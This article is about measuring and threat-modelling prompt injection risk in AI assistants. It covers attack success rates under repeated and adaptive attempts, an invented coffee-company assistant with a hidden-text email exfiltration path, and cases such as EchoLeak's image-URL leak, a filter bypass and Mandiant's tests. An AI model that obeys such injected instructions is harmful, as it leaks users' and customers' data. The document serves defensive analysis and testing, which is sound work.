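In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.x and Meta's Llama models. Only Anthropic showed how an attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no prompt injection results, and Meta used a set of 97 agent tasks without repeated attempts.

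The next table compares reported results with the independent formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from an earlier VentureBeat article. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* by Schneier (2026), who quotes Anthropic's report.

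| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Independent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% in 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, a different Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
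| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

Wherever attacks succeeded at all, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some combinations of attack and task work fairly often and others hardly ever do. A simple model with two groups of test cases fits the Opus 4.5 results closely. If attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the cases and never in the rest, the formula gives overall success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures could fit these three results equally well. If this one is roughly right, repeating the same attacks beyond 100 attempts would gain very little, but a new attack might work in the cases where these failed.

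A team that knows only the single-attempt success rate can use the formula for independent attempts as a cautious estimate against an attacker who repeats the tested attacks. A measured curve is better if it extends to the number of attempts the team expects. Neither method covers an attacker whose attacks are better than the ones tested.

In the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards around the model reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Differences between models can be larger. On the benchmark that Schneier reports, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between models comes from the developer of the best-scoring model, although Gray Swan designed the test.

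Results for one model can differ just as much between tests. Opus 4.5 had a single-attempt rate of 4.7% in the first row of the table but only 0.5% in the contest where attackers also had to hide the harm. In that contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The contest average includes many weak or exploratory attempts, whereas the 4.7% comes from attacks that the testers already considered very strong.

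The rating also depends on whether a success rate is measured per agent or per attempt. Towards AI describes a study on Gray Swan's platform with 44 scenarios, in which at least one attack succeeded against nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts. Success rates by type of attack ranged from 7.0% for conflicting objectives to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality. The near-100% figure is a share of agents, so it can't be used as a success rate per attempt. Towards AI also expresses some doubts about the study's method.

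According to VentureBeat, one of the benchmarks for Opus 4.8 came from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic reported its results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The 15-attempt figures come from a different benchmark, and Anthropic also describes a new benchmark in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The attacks and the number of attempts both changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the fall from 63% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress. Progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to judge, since both models faced the same test.

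The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, but the title is too optimistic, because up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable by the rule of three (3/129).

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test. Developers can train a model to resist those attacks, or similar ones, and the score then improves even if the model remains weak against others. Real attackers see some of their failures and change their approach.

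Consider a hypothetical attack with a success rate of 0.1%. If the rate stays constant, the attack has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the attacker learns from the failures and doubles the rate after every 20 attempts, reaching 1.6% for the last 20, that chance rises to 46%. A test that only repeats the original attack would measure the 0.1% correctly but underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts.

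Adaptive tests are meant to include this learning. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 report the Gray Swan benchmark separately from tests against adaptive attackers. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against a "Best-of-N" attacker, which generates many versions of an attack to find one that works. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, quotes the result as a 1% success rate with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic said this "still represents meaningful risk".

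The value of an adaptive test depends on how strong its attacker is. A program that rewords known attacks may never produce a new kind, and a contest ends after a few weeks. A test can also make the attacker stronger than most real ones by giving instant feedback. Someone who emails the clinic may get no reply and so learn nothing from the attempt. The clinic can keep that advantage by not sending error messages that reveal why its filter rejected an email. This helps less if the attacker can rent the same model and practise in private.

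Shared models also change the calculation for attackers with many targets. If one email has a 0.1% chance of working at each of 10,000 clinics, the attacker can expect about ten successes. But if all the clinics use the same assistant with the same settings, the email will tend to succeed or fail at many of them together. It might fail everywhere for months, and then a new version of the email might work at thousands of clinics on the same day.

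### Putting probabilities on ATT&CK tactics

Some researchers have tried to calculate the risk of a whole attack from its steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The models concern attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI systems. Each one multiplies four factors to get the expected harm in a year:

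Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues select the ATT&CK tactics that an attack can't do without and multiply their probabilities. Each probability is conditional on success in the previous tactic. Their detailed example is a group of about ten criminals that exploits flaws in the public-facing systems of small and medium-sized companies, steals data, encrypts files and demands a ransom. These are the estimates without help from AI:

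| Tactic | Most likely | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and Resource Development, each | 100% | 100% |
| Initial Access | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70% to 90% |
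| Impact: disrupting the victim's systems | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Impact: getting paid | 30% | 15% to 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6% chance that an attack works technically and about a 2% chance that it also earns a ransom. For technical success, the low values give 0.1% and the high values give 43%. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless they share a bias.

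Murray and colleagues handle the uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, then multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. Each repetition uses values from only one expert, so that the expert's general optimism or pessimism carries through the calculation.

Sometimes an attacker has two routes through a step. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is:

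P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If an attacker can try two independent routes, one with a 40% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. If a defender blocks only the 50% route, the attacker still has a 40% chance of success.

There is fairly little evidence for these numbers, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet. Murray and colleagues made three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts in a year. They derived 150 from the criminals' working time, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a group motivated, then chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attacks succeed, so an error in that rate would also affect the estimated number of attempts.

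The estimates of AI's contribution are less certain still. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated how an AI system that could solve certain benchmark tasks would change each factor, but only for the ransomware example. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing five invented experts. Claude also judged the ransomware example, where its probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The calculations also use a score of 12.5% on one of the benchmarks as the state of the art, as of October 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

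A team can use the model's structure without its numbers. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, so the team can look for the step where that is easiest. The clinic can't do much about reconnaissance, which is set at 100% in the model, but it can restrict what an intruder reaches after the first login.

Other scoring methods combine likelihood and impact with more adjustments. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) use more than 1,200 recorded incidents to sort AI failures into 29 groups, and adjust each score for factors such as regulation and where the system is used. They also run simulations because they think a single fixed score makes a changeable system look too stable. But incident records, like ATLAS's maturity grades, don't show how many similar systems ran without trouble.

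### Reduce the likelihood or limit the consequences?

A team can respond to these uncertain rates by estimating how likely an attack is to succeed and reducing that likelihood, for example with a more resistant model or better filters. Or it can assume that someone will eventually subvert the model, and use fixed permissions to limit what the model can then do.

Suppose an attacker sends the clinic's assistant 1,000 malicious emails a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and the assistant can read the records of all 5,000 patients. The chance of at least one success is 86%. A better model that cuts the rate to 0.02% would lower that chance to 18%, but a success could still expose all 5,000 records. If the clinic instead kept the old model and had the booking server release only one patient's record per email, the chance would stay at 86%, but the attacker would get only about two records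 a year, one per success. The clinic could do better by releasing only the sender's own record.

| | Reduce the likelihood | Limit the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Typical measures | A more resistant model, filters, extra training | Narrow permissions, spending limits, human approval |
| Evidence that they work | Success rates from repeated attacks | Confirmation that ordinary code refuses forbidden actions |
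| Main costs | Testing after every significant change, and honest messages blocked by mistake | Useful tasks the assistant can no longer do, and staff time |
| Remaining risk | A rare success may do full damage | Frequent small successes, and harm within the permitted actions |

The team has to repeat the work of reducing likelihood for each new version of the system, because a test result applies only to the version tested. A filter also blocks some honest messages. If the clinic receives 20,000 genuine emails a year and its filter wrongly stops 1% of them, staff have to find and answer 200. Stricter settings would catch more attacks but also stop more emails from patients.

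Fixed permissions make the assistant less useful to the clinic. A parent might write about a child's appointment, or a carer about an elderly patient's, and the server would refuse both unless somebody had recorded the relationship. If staff approve each exception, this takes time, and they may start approving requests without reading them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list controls of both kinds, from filtering retrieved documents to requiring confirmation for important actions, but they don't measure these drawbacks for any of them. A team would have to run a trial to find out how many legitimate requests its limits block.

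When an attack could cause severe or irreversible harm, limiting the consequences is safer than relying on a low success rate. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the probabilistic behaviour of models with security properties, which either hold or don't. A clinic's duty not to publish its patient list is one such property, and a low attack success rate doesn't fulfil it. Willison accepts that developers have made prompt injection much harder, but he advises against deploying a system in which it could cause irreversible damage.

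WorkOS uses Anthropic's results to make a similar argument. It says the coding environment was safe because the model could take only a narrow range of actions there, so even a fully persuaded model could have done little damage. That is plausible, but the reported results don't establish it. The coding and graphical tests differed in other ways too, and the model may have recognised the attacks more easily while coding. WorkOS also sells access controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

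A team has more reason to reduce likelihood when permissions can't separate harm from useful work. An assistant that answers questions about painkillers needs permission to write about doses, and the same permission lets it write a wrong dose. The clinic could stop the assistant from answering medical questions. Otherwise, it has to rely on the model's accuracy, tests with many attempts and a dentist who checks the answers.

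## What does a combined threat model of one AI assistant look like?

A combined threat model links a system diagram to a list of threats, matches each step of an attack to its catalogue entry, and attaches a test to each defence. The example below is for a company that leases coffee machines to 8,000 offices. The company and its figures are invented, and the probabilities are assumptions.

### The system

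Sales staff type questions to the assistant in a browser. The assistant searches incoming email and internal documents, looks up customer records and sends replies by email. It also saves notes and reads them in later sessions. The company rents the model.

| Component | What it does | Does its behaviour vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Receives mail from anyone and sends the assistant's mail | No |
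| Search index | Finds emails and documents that match a question | The code doesn't, but the results change as people add text |
| Prompt builder | Joins the question, the search results and saved notes | The code doesn't, but the contents do |
| Rented model | Writes replies and requests tool calls | Yes, through sampling and the provider's updates |
| Memory | Stores notes for later sessions | The store doesn't, but the model chooses what to save |
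| Tool server | Carries out the model's requests to look up a customer or send mail | No |
| Customer database | Holds addresses, contracts and invoices | No |
| Browser window | Shows replies to staff, including links and images | No |

The data flows are:

- Outside sender → mail server → search index → prompt builder → model
- Employee's question → prompt builder → model → browser window
- Model → memory → prompt builder, in a later session
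- Model → tool server → customer database, and the record back to the model
- Model → tool server → mail server → recipient

The team draws four trust boundaries: where outside email enters, where prompts go to the model's provider, where the model's requests reach the tool server, and where mail leaves the company. The team draws no boundary at the browser window because only staff use it.

Theft of the model is out of scope because the coffee company has no copy of it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a client whose leaders asked for defences against model theft and poisoned training data, although its application called another company's model and its systems held neither the model nor any training data. The coffee company's team records the integrity of the provider's training data as an assumption it can't check and spends its time on the parts it controls.

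### STRIDE at two boundaries

The team applies STRIDE first where outside email enters, because a stranger controls that text, and where the model's requests reach the tool server, because the model's output turns into an action there.

| Threat type | Outside email enters | The model's requests reach the tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes as a customer | Another program sends requests as the assistant |
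| Tampering | Hidden text changes what the model does | A customer name in a request contains a database command |
| Repudiation | The log keeps the reply but not the emails behind it | The log names the assistant but not the employee who asked |
| Information disclosure | A reply tells a stranger which tools the assistant has | A permitted request sends one customer's record to someone else |
| Denial of service | Thousands of emails fill the index with junk | Repeated lookups slow the database |
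| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text gets the use of an employee's access | The assistant reads records that the employee may not see |

Some of these are ordinary flaws with standard fixes. Mandiant's testers found several AI interfaces, including a chatbot's order-number lookup, that let them run their own database commands. Parameterised queries protect a tool server against this just as they protect a website. One agent also listed its internal tools and programming interfaces when the testers asked.

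The hardest threat in the table is a stranger using an employee's access. The model can query the customer database, and it reads email from strangers who can't. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, says indirect prompt injection can let someone extract the user's data or cause the system to act with the user's credentials in ways the user didn't intend. The path below involves both.

### One hostile email, step by step

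An email asks for a quote for twelve coffee machines. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for the assistant to send the contact details and contract prices of fifty customers to an outside address. Two days later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise new enquiries. The employee won't see the white text, but the model receives it. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that an injection only has to be in content that the model processes.

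The identifiers below come from ATLAS 2026.07 and ATT&CK version 20.

| Step | Technique | Proposed defence | Where no entry fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email reaches the mailbox and the index | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | D3FEND: Email Filtering | |
| 2. The search retrieves it with the employee's question | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Leave mail from unknown senders out of general searches | |
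| 3. The model follows the hidden text | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001; ATT&CK T1698) | Mark outside text as untrusted; AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | D3FEND links no defence to this step, and no catalogue has an entry for a model that obeys on one run and refuses on the next |
| 4. The assistant reads customer records | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | D3FEND: User Account Permissions | |
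| 5. The assistant mails the records out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | D3FEND: Outbound Traffic Filtering; human approval | |

The team chose the D3FEND techniques by looking at the email, the account and the outgoing traffic separately. The table lists these techniques by name only because, according to MITRE's *D3FEND Resources*, MITRE changed how it forms D3FEND identifiers in December 2025. MITRE grades the ATLAS techniques in the first four steps as "demonstrated" and the one in the last step as "realized", but the team doesn't convert these grades into probabilities.

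For step 3, Microsoft uses firmly worded system prompts and Spotlighting, a method that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt. Logging helps only after this step has happened.

Mandiant also advises companies to watch for illogical sequences of tool use, such as a database lookup followed immediately by a call to an outside service. This assistant's job is to look up a customer and then send mail, so normal use would constantly trigger that alarm. A more useful alarm would check whether the recipient's address belongs to the customer whose record the assistant has just read.

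The email's hidden text could also take effect later, through the assistant's memory. Suppose the company blocks all tool calls while outside text is in the prompt. The hidden text could still tell the assistant to save a note (AML.T0080.000) or to wait for the employee's next request (AML.T0094). MITRE warns that such a delay can get around this kind of block. The prompt builder should therefore label any note that the model writes after reading outside text, and the company should also block tool calls while a labelled note is in the prompt.

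An attacker may not need to send an email, in which case a filter on incoming email would not catch the attack. In one of Mandiant's tests, a flaw in an application's access permissions let the testers plant a prompt in a user's profile by changing a user ID. The agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in.

### Mail to the wrong customer

The company has two customers called Northgate Printing and Northgate Plumbing. An employee asks the assistant to send Northgate its latest invoice. On some runs, the assistant asks which customer the employee means. On others, it picks one itself, and sometimes it sends Northgate Printing's invoice to Northgate Plumbing.

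ATLAS and ATT&CK have no entry for this, because nobody is attacking. The team gives the path its own identifier, H1, and describes the hazard as a customer's record leaving for an address that isn't that customer's. The team assumes that:

- the assistant sends 60,000 emails to customers each year;
- 2% of the requests behind them fit more than one customer, which is 1,200 requests;
- the assistant goes ahead without asking in 10% of those, or 120;
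- half of those emails, or 60 a year, carry one customer's record to another.

A demonstration with one ambiguous request would probably go well, since the assistant asks 90% of the time.

### Assumed probabilities for the hostile email

Each probability below is an assumption, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The email reaches the mailbox and the index | 80% |
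| The search retrieves it | 25% |
| The model follows the hidden text | 5% |
| The assistant gets the customer records | 50% |
| The mail leaves the company | 80% |

The whole path therefore succeeds for 0.4% of hostile emails:

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.004

The team should expect about four of 1,000 hostile emails to succeed. If the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or 98%. If one attacker sends the same email 1,000 times, the results will be more alike, so the chance will be lower.

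The 5% for the model is close to the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 5's rate of 0.2% instead, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 emails falls from 98% to 15%. The two rates come from different benchmarks, so the team shouldn't treat the drop as the benefit of changing models, but it does show how much the result depends on this one assumption. The company needs its own measurement for this step before any other.

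### Adding a filter and human approval

The company considers two changes. One is a filter that checks each email before it enters the index and catches 90% of the hostile ones that now get through. The other is a rule requiring an employee to approve any email to an address outside the company. The team assumes that employees will mistakenly approve 5% of the messages that contain stolen records.

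| Version | Success per hostile email | Expected successes in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.4% | 4 | 98% |
| Filter only | 0.04% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Approval only | 0.02% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Both | 0.002% | 0.02 | 2% |

The 2% is reassuring only if all the assumptions hold. The filter still lets through 80 of the 800 hostile emails that would otherwise reach the index, and these may be the most carefully written. If the model follows 10% of them instead of 5%, the chance with the filter alone rises from 33% to 55%. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter always misses, the chance returns to 98%.

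A filter that reads only text can also miss instructions in pictures. Mandiant's testers put a prompt inside an image displayed at one pixel by one pixel, too small for a person to notice but still readable by the model. The filter doesn't examine internal documents either, or notes that the assistant saved before the company installed the filter.

Approval depends on people's attention. At 60,000 emails a year, staff would have to check about 240 each working day. At 30 seconds each, that is two hours of dull work, and almost every message would be harmless. If staff grow careless and approve 30% of the emails containing stolen records instead of 5%, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from 2% to 11% with both changes in place, and from 18% to 70% with approval alone.

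The rule also covers only mail to outside addresses, so a hidden instruction could make the assistant send the records to a colleague whose mailbox forwards everything to a private account. Approval also doesn't prevent a false note in memory or a misleading summary on an employee's screen.

Neither change does much to stop emails going to the wrong Northgate. The filter has no effect, because there is no hostile email to catch. Approval helps somewhat, but an ordinary invoice addressed to a real customer looks far more normal than a list of fifty customers addressed to a stranger. If staff notice 40% of the mistakes, 36 wrong emails a year still go out.

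A third change, to the tool server's ordinary code, would address the hazard. Once the server has released a customer's record in a session, it sends mail only to the address on file for that customer and refuses to release any other customer's record. This would prevent the server from mailing the printer's invoice to the plumber or customer records to the attacker's address. The team found this rule by thinking about an accident, but it is probably also the best defence here against the attack.

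The address rule also has gaps. Someone who steals an employee's password could change the address on file, which is an ordinary attack with a valid account (T1078). The assistant could also save a record as a note and mail it in a later session, so the server has to track which notes contain customer data. Some legitimate mail also breaks the rule, such as an invoice that a customer asks the company to send to the customer's accountant. If such exceptions make up 5% of mail, staff have to approve about 12 messages a day instead of 240, so they are more likely to read each one.

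### Would the method have found EchoLeak?

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. Aim Security discovered it and published the details in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions for Copilot to put confidential text into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search could retrieve the email together with confidential documents. If Copilot followed the instructions, the employee's browser would request the image automatically, without a click, and this request would send the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

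Steps 1 to 3 of the coffee company's threat model describe the first half of the attack (the email, its retrieval and the injection) almost exactly. The model omits the second half because the team assumed that data would leave by mail and drew no boundary at the browser window. Human approval and the address rule would not have stopped the attack, because the data did not leave by mail.

ATLAS could have filled this gap. Its entry for LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) describes an image whose address carries private data to an attacker's server. MITRE created the entry in April 2025, about two months before Aim Security published its findings. A team would have had a good chance of noticing the browser if it had compared every arrow leaving the model with ATLAS's techniques for taking data out, instead of looking up entries only for the path it had already imagined.

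Either team would have missed some of the detail. Aim Security got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions by wording the email as if it addressed the human reader. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so Aim Security routed the request through an approved Microsoft service. A threat model can record that an approved site might pass requests on to other sites, but finding the particular service took people who were trying to break the product.

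### Would it have found the copied repositories?

In the Mandiant test that Help Net Security describes, testers talked an internal assistant into copying private code to their own GitHub account.

The STRIDE table covers this case, but the hostile-email path doesn't, because the persuasion didn't depend on a stranger's email turning up in a search. At the tool server, the team asked whether a permitted request could send data to the wrong party, and that question applies however the attacker's words reached the model. With a code store in place of the customer database, the question leads almost directly to the finding that the assistant can read private repositories and write to repositories the company doesn't own.

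The method would probably have found the threat, but the team could still have repeated the company's mistake of approving all of GitHub instead of only its own accounts. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness by using an approved Microsoft service to reach an unapproved server.

No catalogue entry quite fits the step in which the testers gave the assistant an access token for their own repository. MITRE's entry for application access tokens (AML.T0091.000) covers tokens stolen from a victim, so the team would need to describe this step in its own words. As a simple control, the tool server should use only credentials from the company's own store and ignore any that appear in a prompt.

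These checks are generous to the method, because it is easier to find a flaw in a diagram after reading how someone exploited it.

### The resulting threat model

After the two checks, the team adds a boundary at the browser window and a path for people who talk to the assistant directly.

| Path | Catalogue entries | Main defences | Estimate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1. A hostile email gets customer records mailed out | AML.T0093, T0070, T0051.001 (ATT&CK T1698), T0085.001, T0086 | Filter, approval and address rule | 98% falls to 2% over 1,000 emails, before the address rule | Better-written emails, careless approval and changed addresses |
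| P2. A hostile email plants a note | AML.T0080.000, T0094 | Label notes by source and limit tools while a labelled note is in use | None yet | Hostile text that employees paste in themselves |
| P3. A reply contains an image that carries data out | AML.T0077 | The browser window loads no outside images | None yet | Links that employees click |
| P4. Someone persuades the assistant directly | AML.T0051.000, T0086 | List destinations by account; ignore credentials in prompts | None yet | Misuse of the company's own accounts |
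| H1. The assistant mails the wrong customer | None | Address rule | 60 emails a year; 36 with approval alone | Wrong addresses on file |

Three rows have no estimate because the team has no basis for one. It can still put the defences for P3 and P4 in place immediately, since they are fixed rules in ordinary code.

### The test plan

Testers need to run each test of the model repeatedly because its behaviour varies. For a rule in ordinary code, they need only one run for each way around it that they can think of.

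| Test | Runs | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Send outside mail without approval | One per route: main recipient, copy, blind copy, forwarding rule and calendar invitation | The server must refuse every attempt |
| Mail a record to an address not on file | One for each of 20 combinations, including lookups of two customers and a record saved as a note | The server must refuse every attempt |
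| Show an outside image in a reply | One per image format and approved site | The browser must request nothing |
| Run hostile emails through the filter | 1,000 emails with different wordings, once each | A catch rate near 90%, to within about 2 percentage points |
| Run honest emails through the filter | 3,000 emails, once each | If the filter blocks none, it probably blocks fewer than 0.1% |
| Give the model hostile emails that passed the filter | 400 emails, 5 runs each | A success rate near 5%, to within 1 to 2 percentage points |
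| Try to plant a note | 100 emails, 10 runs each, with a new session after each run | With no successes, a rate below 0.3% if the runs are independent |
| Add fake leaks to the approval queue | 60 messages over a month | If staff approve 3, a true rate somewhere between about 1% and 14% |
| Ask for a customer with an ambiguous name | 50 pairs of names, 20 runs each | How often the assistant goes ahead without asking |

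Running one email many times gives less information than running the same number of different emails once each. In the note test, if each email always produces the same result, the 1,000 runs amount to 100 tests, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.3%.

The testers need 400 emails that pass the filter, but only about 100 of the first 1,000 will. They could write another 3,000 or revise the blocked ones until they pass. Revising is closer to what a determined attacker would do, and it will probably give a higher success rate at the next step.

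The team can automate the model tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has written prompt injection scenarios for company chatbots as scripts for Ansible, a tool that sets up and runs software automatically. Testers can choose which model the scripts run against. The company could use the same design to repeat its 2,000 runs on a new model before switching to it.

Testing the whole path at once would not be practical. With both changes in place, an estimated one in 50,000 hostile emails would succeed, and the team would need about 150,000 runs without a success to support that estimate. The team has to test the steps separately, and each test should use only the emails that got through the previous step.

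## How can a team tell whether its threat model is sound and current?

A threat model can look finished and still omit most of the real threats. In one study of STRIDE, student teams missed almost two real threats for every one they found, and they seemed unaware of it. A team therefore needs to check its threat list against an outside source, such as a second analyst's list or an emulated attack, and to revisit it when the system changes.

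### How many threats do analysts find?

Researchers score a list of threats by its precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and its recall, the share of real threats that are on the list. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen gave 41 master's students in ten teams about 50 pages of documentation for a newspaper's digital publishing system. Each team had about ten days to draw a data flow diagram and list threats with STRIDE. Two security experts then marked the lists.

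In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, the average student team listed 21.1 real threats and 4.9 false ones, and missed 38.7. Mean precision was 0.81 and mean recall was 0.36. True recall may be lower, because the experts counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in an existing catalogue of STRIDE threats. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Spending longer on the task did not reliably help. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers recommend that training warn analysts about overconfidence.

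Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, found a much larger share of false threats than in the original experiment. Their 45 students, nearly all in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Mean precision was 0.40 for pairs that went through the diagram one element at a time and 0.43 for pairs that went through it one interaction at a time. In the original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, precision was 0.62 and 0.58. The replication's scores were low partly because a threat without a written description counted as false. One pair listed 70 threats, of which 63 were false. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

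Professionals may list fewer false threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams, seven car-industry experts in all, analysing a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. Neither team listed a false threat, but about half of the 27 threats listed by the team using STRIDE were too vague to judge. A vague entry such as "someone could tamper with the update" is hard to call wrong, but a team can't use it to decide what to fix.

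None of these experiments involved an AI system. In a study that did, the researchers would have to run each proposed attack repeatedly before marking the threat false, because an attack that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth run. They would also need to include accidents in the reference list and check whether the analysts' estimates of likelihood matched the measured success rates.

### Estimating what is missing

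A team can get a rough idea of its own recall by having two people work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the analysts list n₁ and n₂ real threats and m threats appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one analyst at the coffee-machine company lists 12 threats, the other lists 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing.

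The formula assumes that one analyst's chance of finding a threat doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both tend to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the team should treat four as a minimum. The team should also remove false threats before calculating the estimate, since these rarely appear on both lists and would raise it.

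### Do analysts choose the same technique?

Even when two analysts notice the same attack, they may file it under different ATT&CK techniques. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90% of sentences and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

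Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two people label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports with any of 211 techniques. Mean agreement (kappa) was 0.68, but only after the two relabelled 981 sentences on which agreement was low. Agreement still fell short of the 0.7 target for 49 of the 114 techniques they used. Twenty-seven techniques appeared only once in the whole set, so the agreement checks, which used samples of about 10%, provide very little evidence about those.

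Other studies report similar levels of agreement. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reviewed existing mappings in 25 reports and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports 0.76 for analysts who followed a written protocol. The protocol may have improved agreement, but the two studies also used different reports.

In one example from *CTI-HAL* (2025), two analysts annotated the same report on a suspected phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. By one way of matching them, 11 were common to both, and the analysts agreed on eight of those, out of about 30 distinct annotations in total. The published agreement score of 0.67 would probably be much lower if it counted passages that only one analyst had marked.

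Some attack techniques are hard to tell apart with the available evidence. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), language models voted on which techniques appeared in sets of recorded network traffic. They often split two against two over pairs such as ordinary communication with a compromised machine (T1071) and theft of data over the same connection (T1041), because both can look like web traffic. The researchers dropped 12 techniques, or 17.6% of their list, because they couldn't resolve the split.

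A disputed label in a threat model is less serious than a missing threat, because two analysts who file a hostile email under different identifiers may still choose the same control. The label matters when someone counts techniques to measure coverage or searches by identifier for everything a new attack affects.

### Language models as drafters

Ryan and colleagues also tested seven open-source language models on their labelled sentences. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

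F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, DeepSeek-V2.5, scored 0.22. If its precision and recall were equal, almost four in five of its labels were wrong and it missed almost four in five of the correct ones. Larger models did better, while changes to the prompt or temperature made no significant difference. The test included no frontier models, and DeepSeek-V2.5 is old, so current models may do much better. The test also covered only labelling past incidents, which is a different task from finding threats in a new design.

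TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI*, by the Gartner analyst William Dupre, recommends using AI tools under human oversight to draw data flows and list threats and mitigations. Dupre gives no error rates, and researchers have rarely tested how well people provide this oversight. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a study plan published before the experiment, notes that earlier experiments had not looked at how to help people judge whether a suggested threat is real. The planned experiment would test whether a diagram or a language model helps.

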